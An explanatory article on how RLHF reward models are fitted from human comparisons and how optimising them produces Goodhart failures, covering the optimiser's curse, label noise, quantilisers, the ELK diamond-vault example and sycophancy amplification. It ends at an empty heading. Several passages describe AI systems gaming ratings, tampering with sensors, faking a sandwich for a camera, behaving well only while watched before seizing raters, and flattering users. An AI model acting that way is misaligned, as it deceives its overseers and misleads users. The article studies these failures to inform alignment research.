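# Learning a reward model from human labels: how rater error, disagreement and manipulation lead to Goodhart failures

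## How human labels become a reward model, and how the result can fail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People called raters look at pairs of outputs and record which of the two is better. Each recorded judgement is a label. A neural network called the reward model learns to predict these labels and can then score outputs nobody has looked at. Developers then train the AI, called the policy, to produce outputs that score well.

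Researchers developed the modern form of the method in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to turn text-predicting language models into assistants, including ChatGPT, and other leading developers followed. The method's weakness is that a reward model only estimates what people approve of, and people give approval hastily, inconsistently, and sometimes without having seen what happened. Training then searches for outputs that the reward model scores highly, and an output can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model is wrong about it.

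### Why developers learn the goal from labels

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, works best when somebody can write the reward down, as with a win in chess or the score in an Atari game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is very unclear which function to use. If the robot maximises a simple approximation instead, it will often get a high reward without doing what the person wanted.

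RLHF only requires people to recognise good behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked them to pick the better one. Each comparison took three to five seconds. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of labelling was enough for the programs to learn most of the games and simulated robot tasks the team tried. About an hour of labelling was enough for a backflip, which has no obvious reward formula. The raters judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and the reward model scored the rest. This makes RLHF economical, because reinforcement learning requires thousands of hours of practice, more than a person could watch.

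Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this approach into a general research programme and stated its assumptions. They assume that a network can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They concede that yes-or-no questions are an exception, but argue that a rater can also ask for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. But an explanation can persuade a rater to accept a wrong answer, and much of the later dispute over RLHF concerns which tasks are easier to evaluate than to do.

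### From comparisons to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the models that preceded ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. Raters then ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the reward model had at least about 200,000 comparisons to learn from.

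To get from comparisons to scores, developers need a rule that links the two. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(r(a) − r(b))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) is the value of output a to the rater. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, so that zero becomes 50% and large positive numbers approach 100%. The choice sharpness β measures how closely a rater's choices follow differences in value. If two answers are worth 2 and 1, a rater with β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. A rater with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time, and a rater with β = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time, which is close to chance. Christiano and colleagues compare this model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

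Nobody observes the values themselves, so fitting runs the formula backwards. The network scores both outputs in each comparison, and training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) derives the standard loss without β. This amounts to setting β = 1, since rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing β.

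Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, *a* and *b*, and 73 choose *a*. If the model scores the answers equally, the average loss is 0.69. If it scores *a* three points higher than *b*, the loss rises to 0.86, because the model confidently predicts *a* but 27 raters chose *b*. The loss is lowest, at 0.58, when the gap is ln(73/27), or about 0.99, where the formula predicts a 73–27 split. Suppose raters also prefer *b* to a third answer, *c*, by 60 to 40, which gives a gap of 0.41. The two gaps add up to 1.40, so although nobody compared *a* with *c*, the model predicts that 80% of raters would choose *a*.

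This makes a reward model useful, but the fitting achieves it by discarding information about individual raters' preferences. The 73–27 split could come from 100 people who each find the choice close, or from 73 who firmly prefer a and 27 who firmly prefer b. The labels are identical in the two cases, so the fitted gap is too.

Raters' mistakes also don't all follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the difference in value grows. Christiano and colleagues thought that people keep some constant chance of error however obvious the answer is, so they assumed that a rater responds at random 10% of the time. Under that assumption, the predicted chance of picking the better clip never exceeds 95%, however much better it is.

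The InstructGPT raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and raters chose independently, each would side with the majority on about 84% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), so roughly one label in six would be on the minority side. Some of those labels are errors and some are honest differences of taste, but we can't tell which are which from the agreement rate. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) formalizes the usual assumption that labels come from a person whose desires fit a single reward function, plus random noise, and warns that reality departs from it in several ways.

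### Optimising against the score

The last step needs no raters. The policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. If nothing limits this shift, the policy can drift into strange text that the reward model has little basis for scoring. Developers therefore penalize the policy for moving away from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence.

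For a trained policy π and a starting policy π₀, the KL divergence is the average of log(π(output)/π₀(output)) over the outputs that π produces. If the starting policy gave each of two answers half the time and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). The divergence is much larger when the trained policy favors outputs that the starting policy rarely gave. For example, it is 6.9 nats if the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave once in a thousand tries.

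The training objective is then:

maximise the average of r(output) − (1/λ) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The optimisation strength λ sets how heavily reward counts against staying close to the starting policy. Many papers write the weight on the KL term as β, which equals 1/λ here and is unrelated to choice sharpness. The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(λr), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose an answer has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 and scores 10 points more than every other answer. The optimal policy gives it 13% of the time at λ = 0.5 and 96% of the time at λ = 1. This is good if the answer deserves its score, but if the 10 points are a reward model error, doubling λ makes an occasional bad answer the usual one.

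Best-of-n is a cruder method that leaves the policy unchanged. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the KL divergence from ordinary sampling as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 3.2 nats for n = 64. The number of draws needed rises quickly with the divergence, and 10 nats would take about 60,000. Small n can still work well. On WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions, best-of-64 outperformed the version that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning.

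The full pipeline worked very well by its own measure, which was raters' approval. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of plain GPT-3 85% of the time. That figure would be just as high if some of the approval were misplaced.

In 2026, a learned preference score is one of several rewards used in training. Developers check mathematics and code automatically, against known answers or by running the program. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how they rely on reward models, written rubrics and AI judges for other tasks, though the resulting scores remain proxies for what people want. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) describes alignment improvements ranging from the composition of the pre-training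 data to grading during reinforcement learning.

### Goodhart's law and the optimiser's curse

The worry about proxies is older than machine learning. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) make the more exact prediction that, past some critical point, optimising an imperfect proxy harder lowers performance on the true objective.

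In RLHF, the proxy reward is the learned score, and the gold reward is whatever standard a researcher uses to check whether outputs really improved. Overoptimisation begins when raising the proxy reward further lowers the gold reward, and the bad result is a Goodhart failure. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on fresh examples of the same task. An overoptimised policy earns more proxy reward even on fresh prompts, but its gold reward falls.

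In the simplest case, random error alone makes the top-scoring answer look better than it is, even when the scorer is honest and unbiased. This effect is called the optimiser's curse. If ten answers are all worth 5, and a scorer rates each one either a point too high or a point too low with equal chance, the scores will average about 5. But the highest score will be 6 unless all ten errors are downward, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance, so the winner is almost certainly overrated.

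When the errors are equally large for every answer, the curse only causes disappointment, because the top-scoring answer is still the best bet even though its score is too high. The curse becomes harmful when some answers have much larger errors than others. This happens with a reward model because its predictions are least accurate for answers far from its training examples.

A made-up case shows how it goes. Suppose 45% of a policy's answers are worth 6 and 45% are worth 4, and the reward model scores all of these correctly. The remaining 10% are odd answers worth nothing. The reward model has never met anything like them, and it scores half of them at 8 and half at −8. Averaged over everything the policy produces, its errors cancel exactly. Best-of-n then gives:

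| n | Average score of the chosen answer | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| 16 | 7.1 | 2.6 |
| 64 | 7.9 | 0.2 |

A little selection for high reward-model scores removes mediocre answers, but more selection favours bad answers that the reward model overrates. A small n or a tight KL limit can reduce this problem by stopping selection early, but a developer who sees only the reward model's scores can't tell when to stop. Experiments have found the same rise and fall in the quality of trained systems. In OpenAI's work on summarisation, policies typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective started to decline.

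### Three ways for learned values to go wrong

The odd answers in that table would not have fooled a reader, but other failures would. Charlie Steiner's *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of essays on learning human values, distinguishes three kinds of failure that can follow when people label things as good or bad and an AI optimises what it learned from the labels.

In one kind of failure, the optimised output is something the raters would have labelled bad if they had seen it. Steiner gives the example of an image optimised to maximise a classifier's "dog" score, which produces a mess of snouts and eyes that no person would call a dog. Lambert describes a language-model equivalent, a reply that repeats some rare word because the repetition happens to raise the score. More labelling helps a lot with this failure, because developers can show the bizarre outputs to raters, collect the bad ratings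 and refit the reward model. Christiano and colleagues found that gathering labels throughout training, instead of all at the start, kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. The following sections concentrate on the two failures that more labels of the same sort do not repair.

One of these is deception of the labelling process. For example, someone or something puts a nice picture over the camera, and the rater sees it and marks the outcome as good. The reward model may predict these labels perfectly, but they no longer depend on what happened in the room. Similarly, the robot hand won approval by only seeming to grasp an object. Steiner points out that a system that learns "good" by imitating the labelling process will, in the limit, learn that good is whatever gets people to press the like button.

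The alternative is to treat labels as evidence about what people value, using a model of how people make mistakes. Bradley–Terry is already a very simple model of this kind. It allows only for random mistakes, which become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows. A rater fooled by a picture will give the same wrong answer every time, so the formula treats the mistake as a real preference. A richer model of human error might do better, but someone has to choose it, and Steiner doubts that there is a single true model of humans.

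The remaining failure arises when people cannot judge the output competently. Similar people disagree about it, or some trivial influence changes their choice. Steiner thinks an AI is unlikely to produce such outputs by chance. It is more likely to produce them after developers patch the system against bizarre outputs and manipulation, because the search then settles on the remaining outputs, which people cannot judge reliably. One of Steiner's examples is whether people should have their minds copied into computers by a process that destroys the original. A person's view on that might depend on the order in which they had read certain books. A rater would still give a label if asked, and the reward model would fit it like any other.

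## The argument over whether rater errors are fatal or tolerable

Collecting more labels of the same kind will not correct the errors of a rater who is fooled every time, but researchers disagree about how much harm those errors do. Some expect them to be fatal once AI systems are powerful enough, while others expect a modest loss of quality. Both sides have argued mostly from thought experiments and from results in other parts of machine learning, so each step in their arguments needs to be checked separately.

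### Yudkowsky's claim

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that rater errors are fatal. In item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that faithfully learns their answers therefore learns their errors as well as their preferences, and gives high scores to outputs that cause people to err. He concludes that a system that perfectly learned the ratings and perfectly maximised them would kill the raters.

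A commenter on Tyre and Wentworth's *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a written dialogue about item 20, gave an example of such an error. If people are asked the most they would spend to save one child from leukaemia, most will say there is no limit. A model that predicts "no limit" correctly predicts their answer but is wrong about their actual preference.

The early steps of the argument are sound. Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time. A reward model that predicts 70% gets an average loss of 0.61, while one that treats the answers as equal predicts 50% and gets 0.69. Training therefore favours the model that has learned the raters' bias toward length. A more capable network learns this bias too, because it is present in the labels.

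The last step also assumes perfect learning and perfect maximisation, whereas developers stop training early and penalise the policy for drifting. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and one of the two participants in the dialogue, points out that item 20 only describes what happens if an AI ends up optimising hard for ratings. A system trained on examples of happy and unhappy people might end up doing something else, and item 20 alone doesn't rule out that the training would work. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that people might solve everything on the list with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he fears that they will have to succeed on the first attempt that matters.

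### Slightly wrong everywhere or badly wrong somewhere

Eli Tyre, the other participant in the dialogue, accepted that raters have biases but asked why a small, predictable error would lead to catastrophe, rather than to people just losing some value in the places where the reward model was wrong.

Wentworth replied that the word "bias" misleads, because it suggests ratings that are roughly right. In many situations, Wentworth thinks, ratings are nowhere near what people want. An approximation that is accurate everywhere does no harm, and a short proof confirms this. Suppose the score r never differs from the true value v by more than ε. Let a be the output with the highest score and b the output that is really best. Then:

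v(a) ≥ r(a) − ε ≥ r(b) − ε ≥ v(b) − 2ε

If every score is within ε of the truth, the output with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however hard the search. For example, if scores are off by at most half a point, the chosen output is within one point of the best. But the condition has to hold for every output the search can reach, and a single worthless output with a very high score breaks it. Wentworth makes an exception for bad outputs that the model also scores as bad, where errors matter less because the search avoids those outputs anyway.

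A reward model that is accurate everywhere is safe, though safety may not require that much accuracy. Another commenter noted that if enormous value is more common than enormous overestimates, and the two are independent, then selecting strongly for high scores still finds valuable outputs. Someone replied that the two aren't independent when people have chosen the wrong measure, because the error then isn't a random amount added to the true value.

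Tyre objected with a more everyday example. At 20, Tyre set out to maximise the number of pages read per day, and drifted into light, quick books. The page count had always been badly wrong about light books, but it had seemed a fair guide because Tyre had read few of them before. The failure looked like plain approximation error because light books are not exotic. But a measure can fail on ordinary cases, as long as the search reaches cases that were rare in the earlier data.

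Wentworth's everyday evidence that human ratings have such regions is that people misremember and mispredict their own happiness. Queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of what people remember of it. People also underestimate how much a long commute will bother them and overestimate the lasting effect of a crippling injury. Wentworth cited much of this from memory, and conceded that mildly optimising such ratings would leave people looking well off but feeling dissatisfied, rather than cause extinction. These examples support the claim that rater errors are regular, but they don't show errors as large as Yudkowsky's conclusion requires. For errors that large, Wentworth turned to AIs that control what raters see or which button they press.

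### Noisy labels on handwritten digits

The best-known objection to the view that rater errors are fatal comes from Zack M. Davis's play *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), in which Simplicia, who is impressed by how well deep learning works, argues with the pessimist Doomimir. Simplicia grants that systematic rater error might favour gaming the ratings, but points out that image classifiers learn well from terrible labels. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't cause a small drop in performance "rather than … death".

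Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) provide the evidence in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They added randomly labelled copies of each correctly labelled image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. With 20 random labels for each clean one, an image of a 3 gets the label "3" about three times, once from the clean label and twice by chance. Each of the nine wrong digits gets about two labels, so the right label is still the most common even though most labels are wrong. Even with 100 random labels for each clean one, when the right label outnumbers each wrong one by only about 11 to 10, the best network correctly classified 91% of digits it hadn't been trained on.

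The network needed more clean labels to tolerate more noise. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

Rolnick and colleagues tested noise biased towards particular wrong digits as well as random noise, which weakens the usual objection that rater error isn't random. With 20 noisy labels for every clean one, accuracy held up until the most common wrong digit was nearly as common as the right one. Biased errors are therefore tolerable as long as the correct label remains the most common. Yudkowsky's argument concerns cases where it doesn't. If most raters fall for the same trick, the most common label is wrong, and collecting more labels only makes the model more confident in it.

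Even a mistake that most raters avoid can do more damage to a reward model than to a digit classifier. The classifier outputs the most likely digit, so minority labels don't change its answer, but a reward model uses the size of the split to set the gap between two answers' scores. Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one by 95 to 5, which gives a fitted gap of 2.94 points. If a fake citation in the wrong answer shifts the vote to 65 to 35, the majority is still right, but the gap shrinks to 0.62. At an optimisation strength of λ = 1, the first gap multiplies the odds of the correct answer by 19 and the second by less than 2.

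The digit experiment also leaves out two things that matter in RLHF. First, its noisy labels could depend on which digit an image showed but not on the image itself, while a rater's mistake often depends on features of the particular output, such as how confidently it is written. Second, nobody searched for images that the classifier would get wrong. Rolnick and colleagues assumed there was no adversary, and noted that networks are very brittle when there is one.

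The result therefore refutes the idea that a network can't learn from mostly wrong labels, but it has little bearing on item 20. Simplicia's broader complaint, that the outcome depends on facts about deep learning that philosophy alone can't supply, holds up better. When she asks Doomimir for empirical evidence, he says he has some, but the doorbell interrupts them. Experiments that corrupt the labels used to train reward models test the question more directly than experiments with digits do.

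### Rating what the policy produces

Tyre's dialogue with Wentworth distinguishes two ways to collect labels. In one, raters score a fixed set of outcomes, such as events taken from news reports or fiction. In the other, they rate whatever the policy produces, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. The second method has the added problem that misleading outputs become rarer if raters catch them and more common if they don't.

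A made-up example shows how this can mislead raters. Suppose 90 of every 100 answers are honest and 10 misrepresent something. Raters catch and reject eight of the ten. They approve 60% of the honest answers and 90% of the misrepresentations they miss, which can look better than the truth. If each round of training makes each kind of answer more or less common in proportion to its approval rate, misrepresentation falls from 10% to 3% after one round, then rises to 10% by the fourth and 56% by the tenth. Raters catch no cases after the first round, so the training still looks successful to them.

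Raters can miss things even when they are smarter than the system they judge. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from MIRI, gives the example of an AI that writes novels. The AI could copy and reword an obscure book, and a reader might have great trouble finding the original. This is a counterexample to the hope that evaluating is easier than doing. Taylor and colleagues discuss having the AI submit a report with each novel listing the works it borrowed from, but nobody knew how to reward honest reports, or what a report should contain to expose offences the designers hadn't thought of.

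A fixed set of outcomes removes the feedback loop from the labels. Tyre first thought this might solve the problem, then saw that it moves the problem to the reward model. Developers still train a policy against that model, and the policy can exploit the model's mistakes as it would have exploited the rater's.

Wentworth expects a capable AI to fail in a worse way, by coming to aim at the ratings themselves. Wherever ratings and real benefit differ in training, the ratings determine the reward. After deployment, such an AI might lock the raters into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. Tyre objected that training would punish such behavior. Wentworth answered that an AI with a good model of its training would behave well in a simulation because the real raters outside were watching, and for the same reason would seize those raters once it could.

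Tyre was not fully persuaded, because simple lessons such as "don't hurt people" might take hold early in training, before the AI had any detailed picture of how ratings work. For this to succeed, the AI must generalise from "stabbing is bad" and "shooting is bad" to a rule against violating people's bodies, or it will find some method of harm that training never covered. But it must not generalise further to "do what gets high ratings", which fits all the same training examples.

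Whether real systems stop at the right place depends on how they work inside. Wentworth claimed, roughly, that an AI is general to the extent that it plans towards goals using a model of the world. Tyre thought that GPT-4 was already fairly general and was probably closer to a collection of overlapping habits than to a planner of that kind. Neither had evidence that would settle the disagreement.

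### Sandwiches and diamonds

The 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues gives an example that is easier to imagine than the mechanical suits. It distinguishes environmental goals, which concern the state of the world, from goals about sensor readings. Suppose people want a system to put food in a room. They train it by placing objects on a scale in front of a camera and labelling the readings, or by having someone in the room press a button when food is there. The training data fit "put food in the room" and "produce these readings" equally well, so the system could instead prop up a realistic picture of a sandwich, put a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person into pressing the button.

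Davis's play mentions a milder failure of this kind. An AI trained on a video game learned to run right instead of getting the coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to fix this. But that fix works because the designers know where the coin is, and training away the fake sandwich similarly requires somebody to know that it is fake.

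More sensors would make the trick harder, but Taylor and colleagues doubt that this can keep pace with a more capable system. They sketch a different remedy. Start from a state G in which the room certainly contains a sandwich. Have the system summarise any state S as a short list of numbers, φ(S), and score the state by its closeness to G:

U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The summary must contain whatever helps to predict future observations. A paper sandwich then scores badly, because moving the camera would reveal the paper. The agenda also gives a case where this version fails, in which the system unplugs its camera and feeds itself a simulated room where every later view shows a sandwich. To fix this, Taylor and colleagues suggest that the summary should change only slowly. The summary inside the simulation would then have to resemble the one from just before, when the system could still have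 looked and found no sandwich. They call this idea plausible but do not formalise it. One obvious worry is that many small changes could still add up to a large one.

The best-known form of the problem comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show after a series of actions, and a planner that picks the actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. In the running example, the AI guards a diamond in a vault. Some plans lose the diamond but tamper with the cameras so that they still show it in place. To predict the footage under such a plan, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, so it holds somewhere inside it the fact that would change people's verdict. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting that fact out.

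An obvious approach is to train another network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond safe?" from the predictor's internal state. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two things the reporter might learn. One is direct translation, which converts what the predictor represents about the world into human terms. The other is the human simulator, which reports what a person would conclude from the observations. Both give the same answer wherever people can judge correctly, but they differ when the camera footage is misleading and everyone believes it. Training on people's labels in those cases favours the simulator. Giving raters better tools reduces the number of such cases, but a capable enough network can simulate the better-equipped rater too.

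Flawless labels would not fully solve the problem. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that if the training answers contain no mistakes, the AI has no reason to prefer telling the truth over telling people what they already believe. Wentworth likewise thinks that all-knowing raters would remove the pressure to game the ratings, but would not settle whether the AI ended up pursuing people's happiness or ratings that indicate it.

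One proposal that received an honourable mention in ARC's contest for solutions, described in *ELK prize results*, considers two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the proposal rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. That would penalise a pure simulator, but a reporter could still earn the reward by saying "safe" in the wrong world.

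The vault thought experiment shows that labels cannot separate the translator from the simulator on the cases people judge correctly. It doesn't show which of them a real network would learn, because that depends on which is easier to learn, and the labels don't determine that.

### Inferring values instead of predicting approval

Steiner suggests treating labels as evidence about values. To do this, a system has to model the person as someone with desires, beliefs and a limited view, and ask which desires would explain the labels. Under this model, someone who approves a paper sandwich wants lunch and has a false belief about the room. Steiner notes that this simplified model of a person won't be the best predictor of the labels. It is useful because it explains a lot for its complexity and allows for a difference between a good outcome and an approved one. A developer who selects models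 purely by how well they predict labels may therefore discard the one that makes this distinction.

With this approach, the difficulty becomes modelling the person accurately. If people rush to stop a robot that is about to run over a baby, a robot with a sound model of them can take this as evidence that it has misunderstood them, but one with a bad model may act badly and then interpret their reactions as confirmation that it was right.

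### Quantilisers

Developers could also accept that the reward model has errors and search less hard for high scores. But telling an AI to stop at "good enough" doesn't rule out extreme plans. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that must make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% confidence. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would meet the requirement.

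A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of a base distribution of actions, for example the top 1% of what an ordinary policy might do. No action can be more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If one in a million ordinary actions is disastrous, a top-1% quantiliser takes a disastrous one at most once in 10,000 times, even if the reward model gives every disaster an excellent score. Taylor and colleagues report that quantilising is the optimal strategy if hidden harms are distributed among actions in the worst possible way, given that the average base action does little harm.

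The KL limit in ordinary RLHF is weaker than a quantiliser's limit because it restricts only the average shift from the base distribution and doesn't cap the probability of individual actions. The top-1% quantiliser has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from its base distribution. A policy with the same KL limit could cause the one-in-a-million disaster 38% of the time.

The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. Take the made-up policy from the optimiser's-curse example, where most answers are worth 6 or 4 but 5% are worthless and outscore everything else. Quantilising gives:

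| Fraction kept | Share of overrated, worthless answers | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5% | 4.5 |
| Top 50% | 10% | 5.4 |
| Top 20% | 25% | 4.5 |
| Top 5% | 100% | 0 |

Keeping the top half does better than any best-of-n setting tried on the same policy, the best of which averaged 4.9. Keeping the top twentieth does very badly, and as with best-of-n, the failure isn't visible in the scores.

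Taylor and colleagues consider the choice of base distribution the main problem. It has to be safe to sample from at random, yet good enough that its top 1% will probably solve the task. For a task that people find very hard, the top 1% of ordinary attempts may all fail. The protection also weakens with repetition, because five top-1% choices in a row can make a particular sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution.

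A quantiliser is most useful against bad outputs that are rare in the base distribution, such as elaborate sensor tampering, and much less useful against common ones. If a fifth of a chatbot's ordinary answers flatter the user and the reward model overrates flattery, a quantiliser that samples from the top 20% may produce only flattering answers.

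## Mathematical results on random and systematic rater error

More labels will average out random rater errors, but if the errors are systematic, for example favoring flattery, training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong tendency in the model.

### Random flips shrink the gap but keep the order

Suppose raters who never slipped would choose answer *a* over answer *b* with probability p, and a random share ε of labels records the opposite of what the rater meant. A label then favours *a* if it was a vote for *a* that survived or a vote for *b* that flipped:

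recorded rate = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε = p(1 − 2ε) + ε

With p = 80% and ε = 0.2, the recorded rate is 68%. Most labels still favour *a*, as they would for any ε below one half. The Bradley–Terry gap between the answers falls from 1.39 to 0.75, so at λ = 1 the optimised policy multiplies the odds of *a* over *b* by 2.1 instead of 4.

Raising λ would correct this for any one pair, but not for all pairs at once, because flips compress strong preferences the most. A 99% preference comes out as 79%, and its gap falls from 4.6 to 1.35, so a terrible answer looks only moderately bad. Lower choice sharpness is easier to undo. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a rater whose sharpness halves, which lowers their accuracy on one pair from 90% to 75%. Every gap also halves, so doubling λ restores the original policy exactly.

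Raters may flip labels more often in one direction than the other. For example, they might choose the worse answer 10% of the time when the better one is on the left and 30% of the time when it is on the right. Shuffling the positions at random gives every pair the same 20% flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses a similar random swap to prove that the problem with uneven flip rates reduces to the one with equal rates.

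Random error mainly increases the number of labels needed. With ε = 0.2, establishing that an option preferred 80% of the time is the favourite takes roughly three to four times as many labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports a test with 300,000 labels, 33.6% of which differed from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend was the same as with clean labels, but the fit was a little looser, probably because noise takes more comparisons to average out.

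Label noise can shrink the gap between two answers' scores without much effect on benchmark results, because benchmarks usually check only which answer scores higher. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), flipping labels hardly changed reward models' benchmark results at first, but the models' confidence in the better answer fell towards 50%. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports benchmark accuracy of 80% with a quarter of the labels randomised, 72% with three quarters and 53%, about chance, with all.

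All of these results assume that the flips are independent of the answers' content. A tired rater's mistakes may fit this assumption, but it fails when a rater prefers answers that agree with people, because nearly all of that rater's mistakes favour the same kind of answer.

### How a lean in the labels grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens to such a lean. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and sort the possible answers by whether they agree with the user. Their analysis assumes unlimited labels and perfect optimisation, so it describes the outcome that training approaches but not how fast it does so.

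Because the optimal policy weights each output's starting probability by exp(λr), for any trait an output can have:

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(trait, exp(λr)) / average of exp(λr)

Both the covariance and the average are over the starting policy's outputs. The trait spreads exactly when outputs that have it tend to carry larger weights. For a yes-or-no trait such as agreement, the result is easier to use as odds. Let m₁ be the average of exp(λr) among agreeing answers, and m₀ the average among correcting ones. Then:

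new odds of agreement = old odds × m₁/m₀

Suppose raters pick the agreeable wrong answer over the correct one 62% of the time, which gives a reward gap of ln(62/38), or 0.49. Suppose also that all agreeing answers get one score, all corrections get the other, and the starting policy agrees 40% of the time (odds of 0.67). At λ = 1 the odds rise by a factor of 1.63 and agreement reaches 52%. At λ = 5 the factor is 11.6 and agreement reaches 89%, so the policy tells most users with false beliefs that they are right, even though raters preferred agreement only 62% of the time.

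If the starting policy had agreed half the time, λ = 1 would have produced 62% agreement, the same as the raters' own rate, and a larger λ would have pushed agreement above that rate. Shapira and colleagues add that there is little agreement to amplify when the starting policy is already sure of the facts. This holds for mild optimisation, since λ = 1 raises an agreement rate of 1% to only 1.6%, but λ = 5 raises it to about 10%.

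When λ is small, exp(λr) is close to 1 + λr, so the test simplifies to comparing mean rewards, and agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher mean. In the case above, this approximation gives a rise of 11.8 percentage points at λ = 1, while the exact rise is 12.1.

The shortcut can give the wrong sign when λ is larger, because a few very high scores then dominate the average weight. Suppose all corrections score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and one in ten scores 3. Corrections have the higher mean, and agreement falls from 40% to 35% at λ = 0.5, but at λ = 2 it rises to 79%. A developer who tried mild optimisation first would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

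### Measuring the lean before training

It would be useful to predict the reward gap from the labels alone. Shapira and colleagues do this by taking every pairing of an agreeing answer with a correcting one, converting the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, and averaging:

B = average of ln(P(agreeing answer wins) / P(correcting answer wins))

If raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, B equals the gap in mean reward. It differs from the win rate because log-odds give heavy weight to answers that almost always lose. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat corrections 60% of the time, while one in ten is outrageous and wins 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet B is −0.09, so very weak optimisation would reduce agreement slightly. But at λ = 1 agreement rises from 40% to 47%, because training drops the outrageous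 answers and keeps the mild ones.

Real preferences rarely fit Bradley–Terry exactly, and when they don't, B and the fitted reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is 0.32 but the gap is −0.07. They also prove that if all the relevant preference rates, both true and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted rates are off by e on average, the gap is at least B − e/(δ(1 − δ)). For example, if the rates lie between 10% and 90% and B is 0.49, the gap is sure to be positive when the fitted rates are off by up to about four percentage points on average.

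Audits of preference data provide evidence that real raters favour agreement, but the theorem doesn't depend on why they do. They might find agreement kinder, or they might share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias toward agreement should be worst where people rate answers to their own questions. This would apply to thumbs-up ratings from users, which OpenAI used in the overly flattering GPT-4o update of 2025.

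### Best-of-n and the experiments

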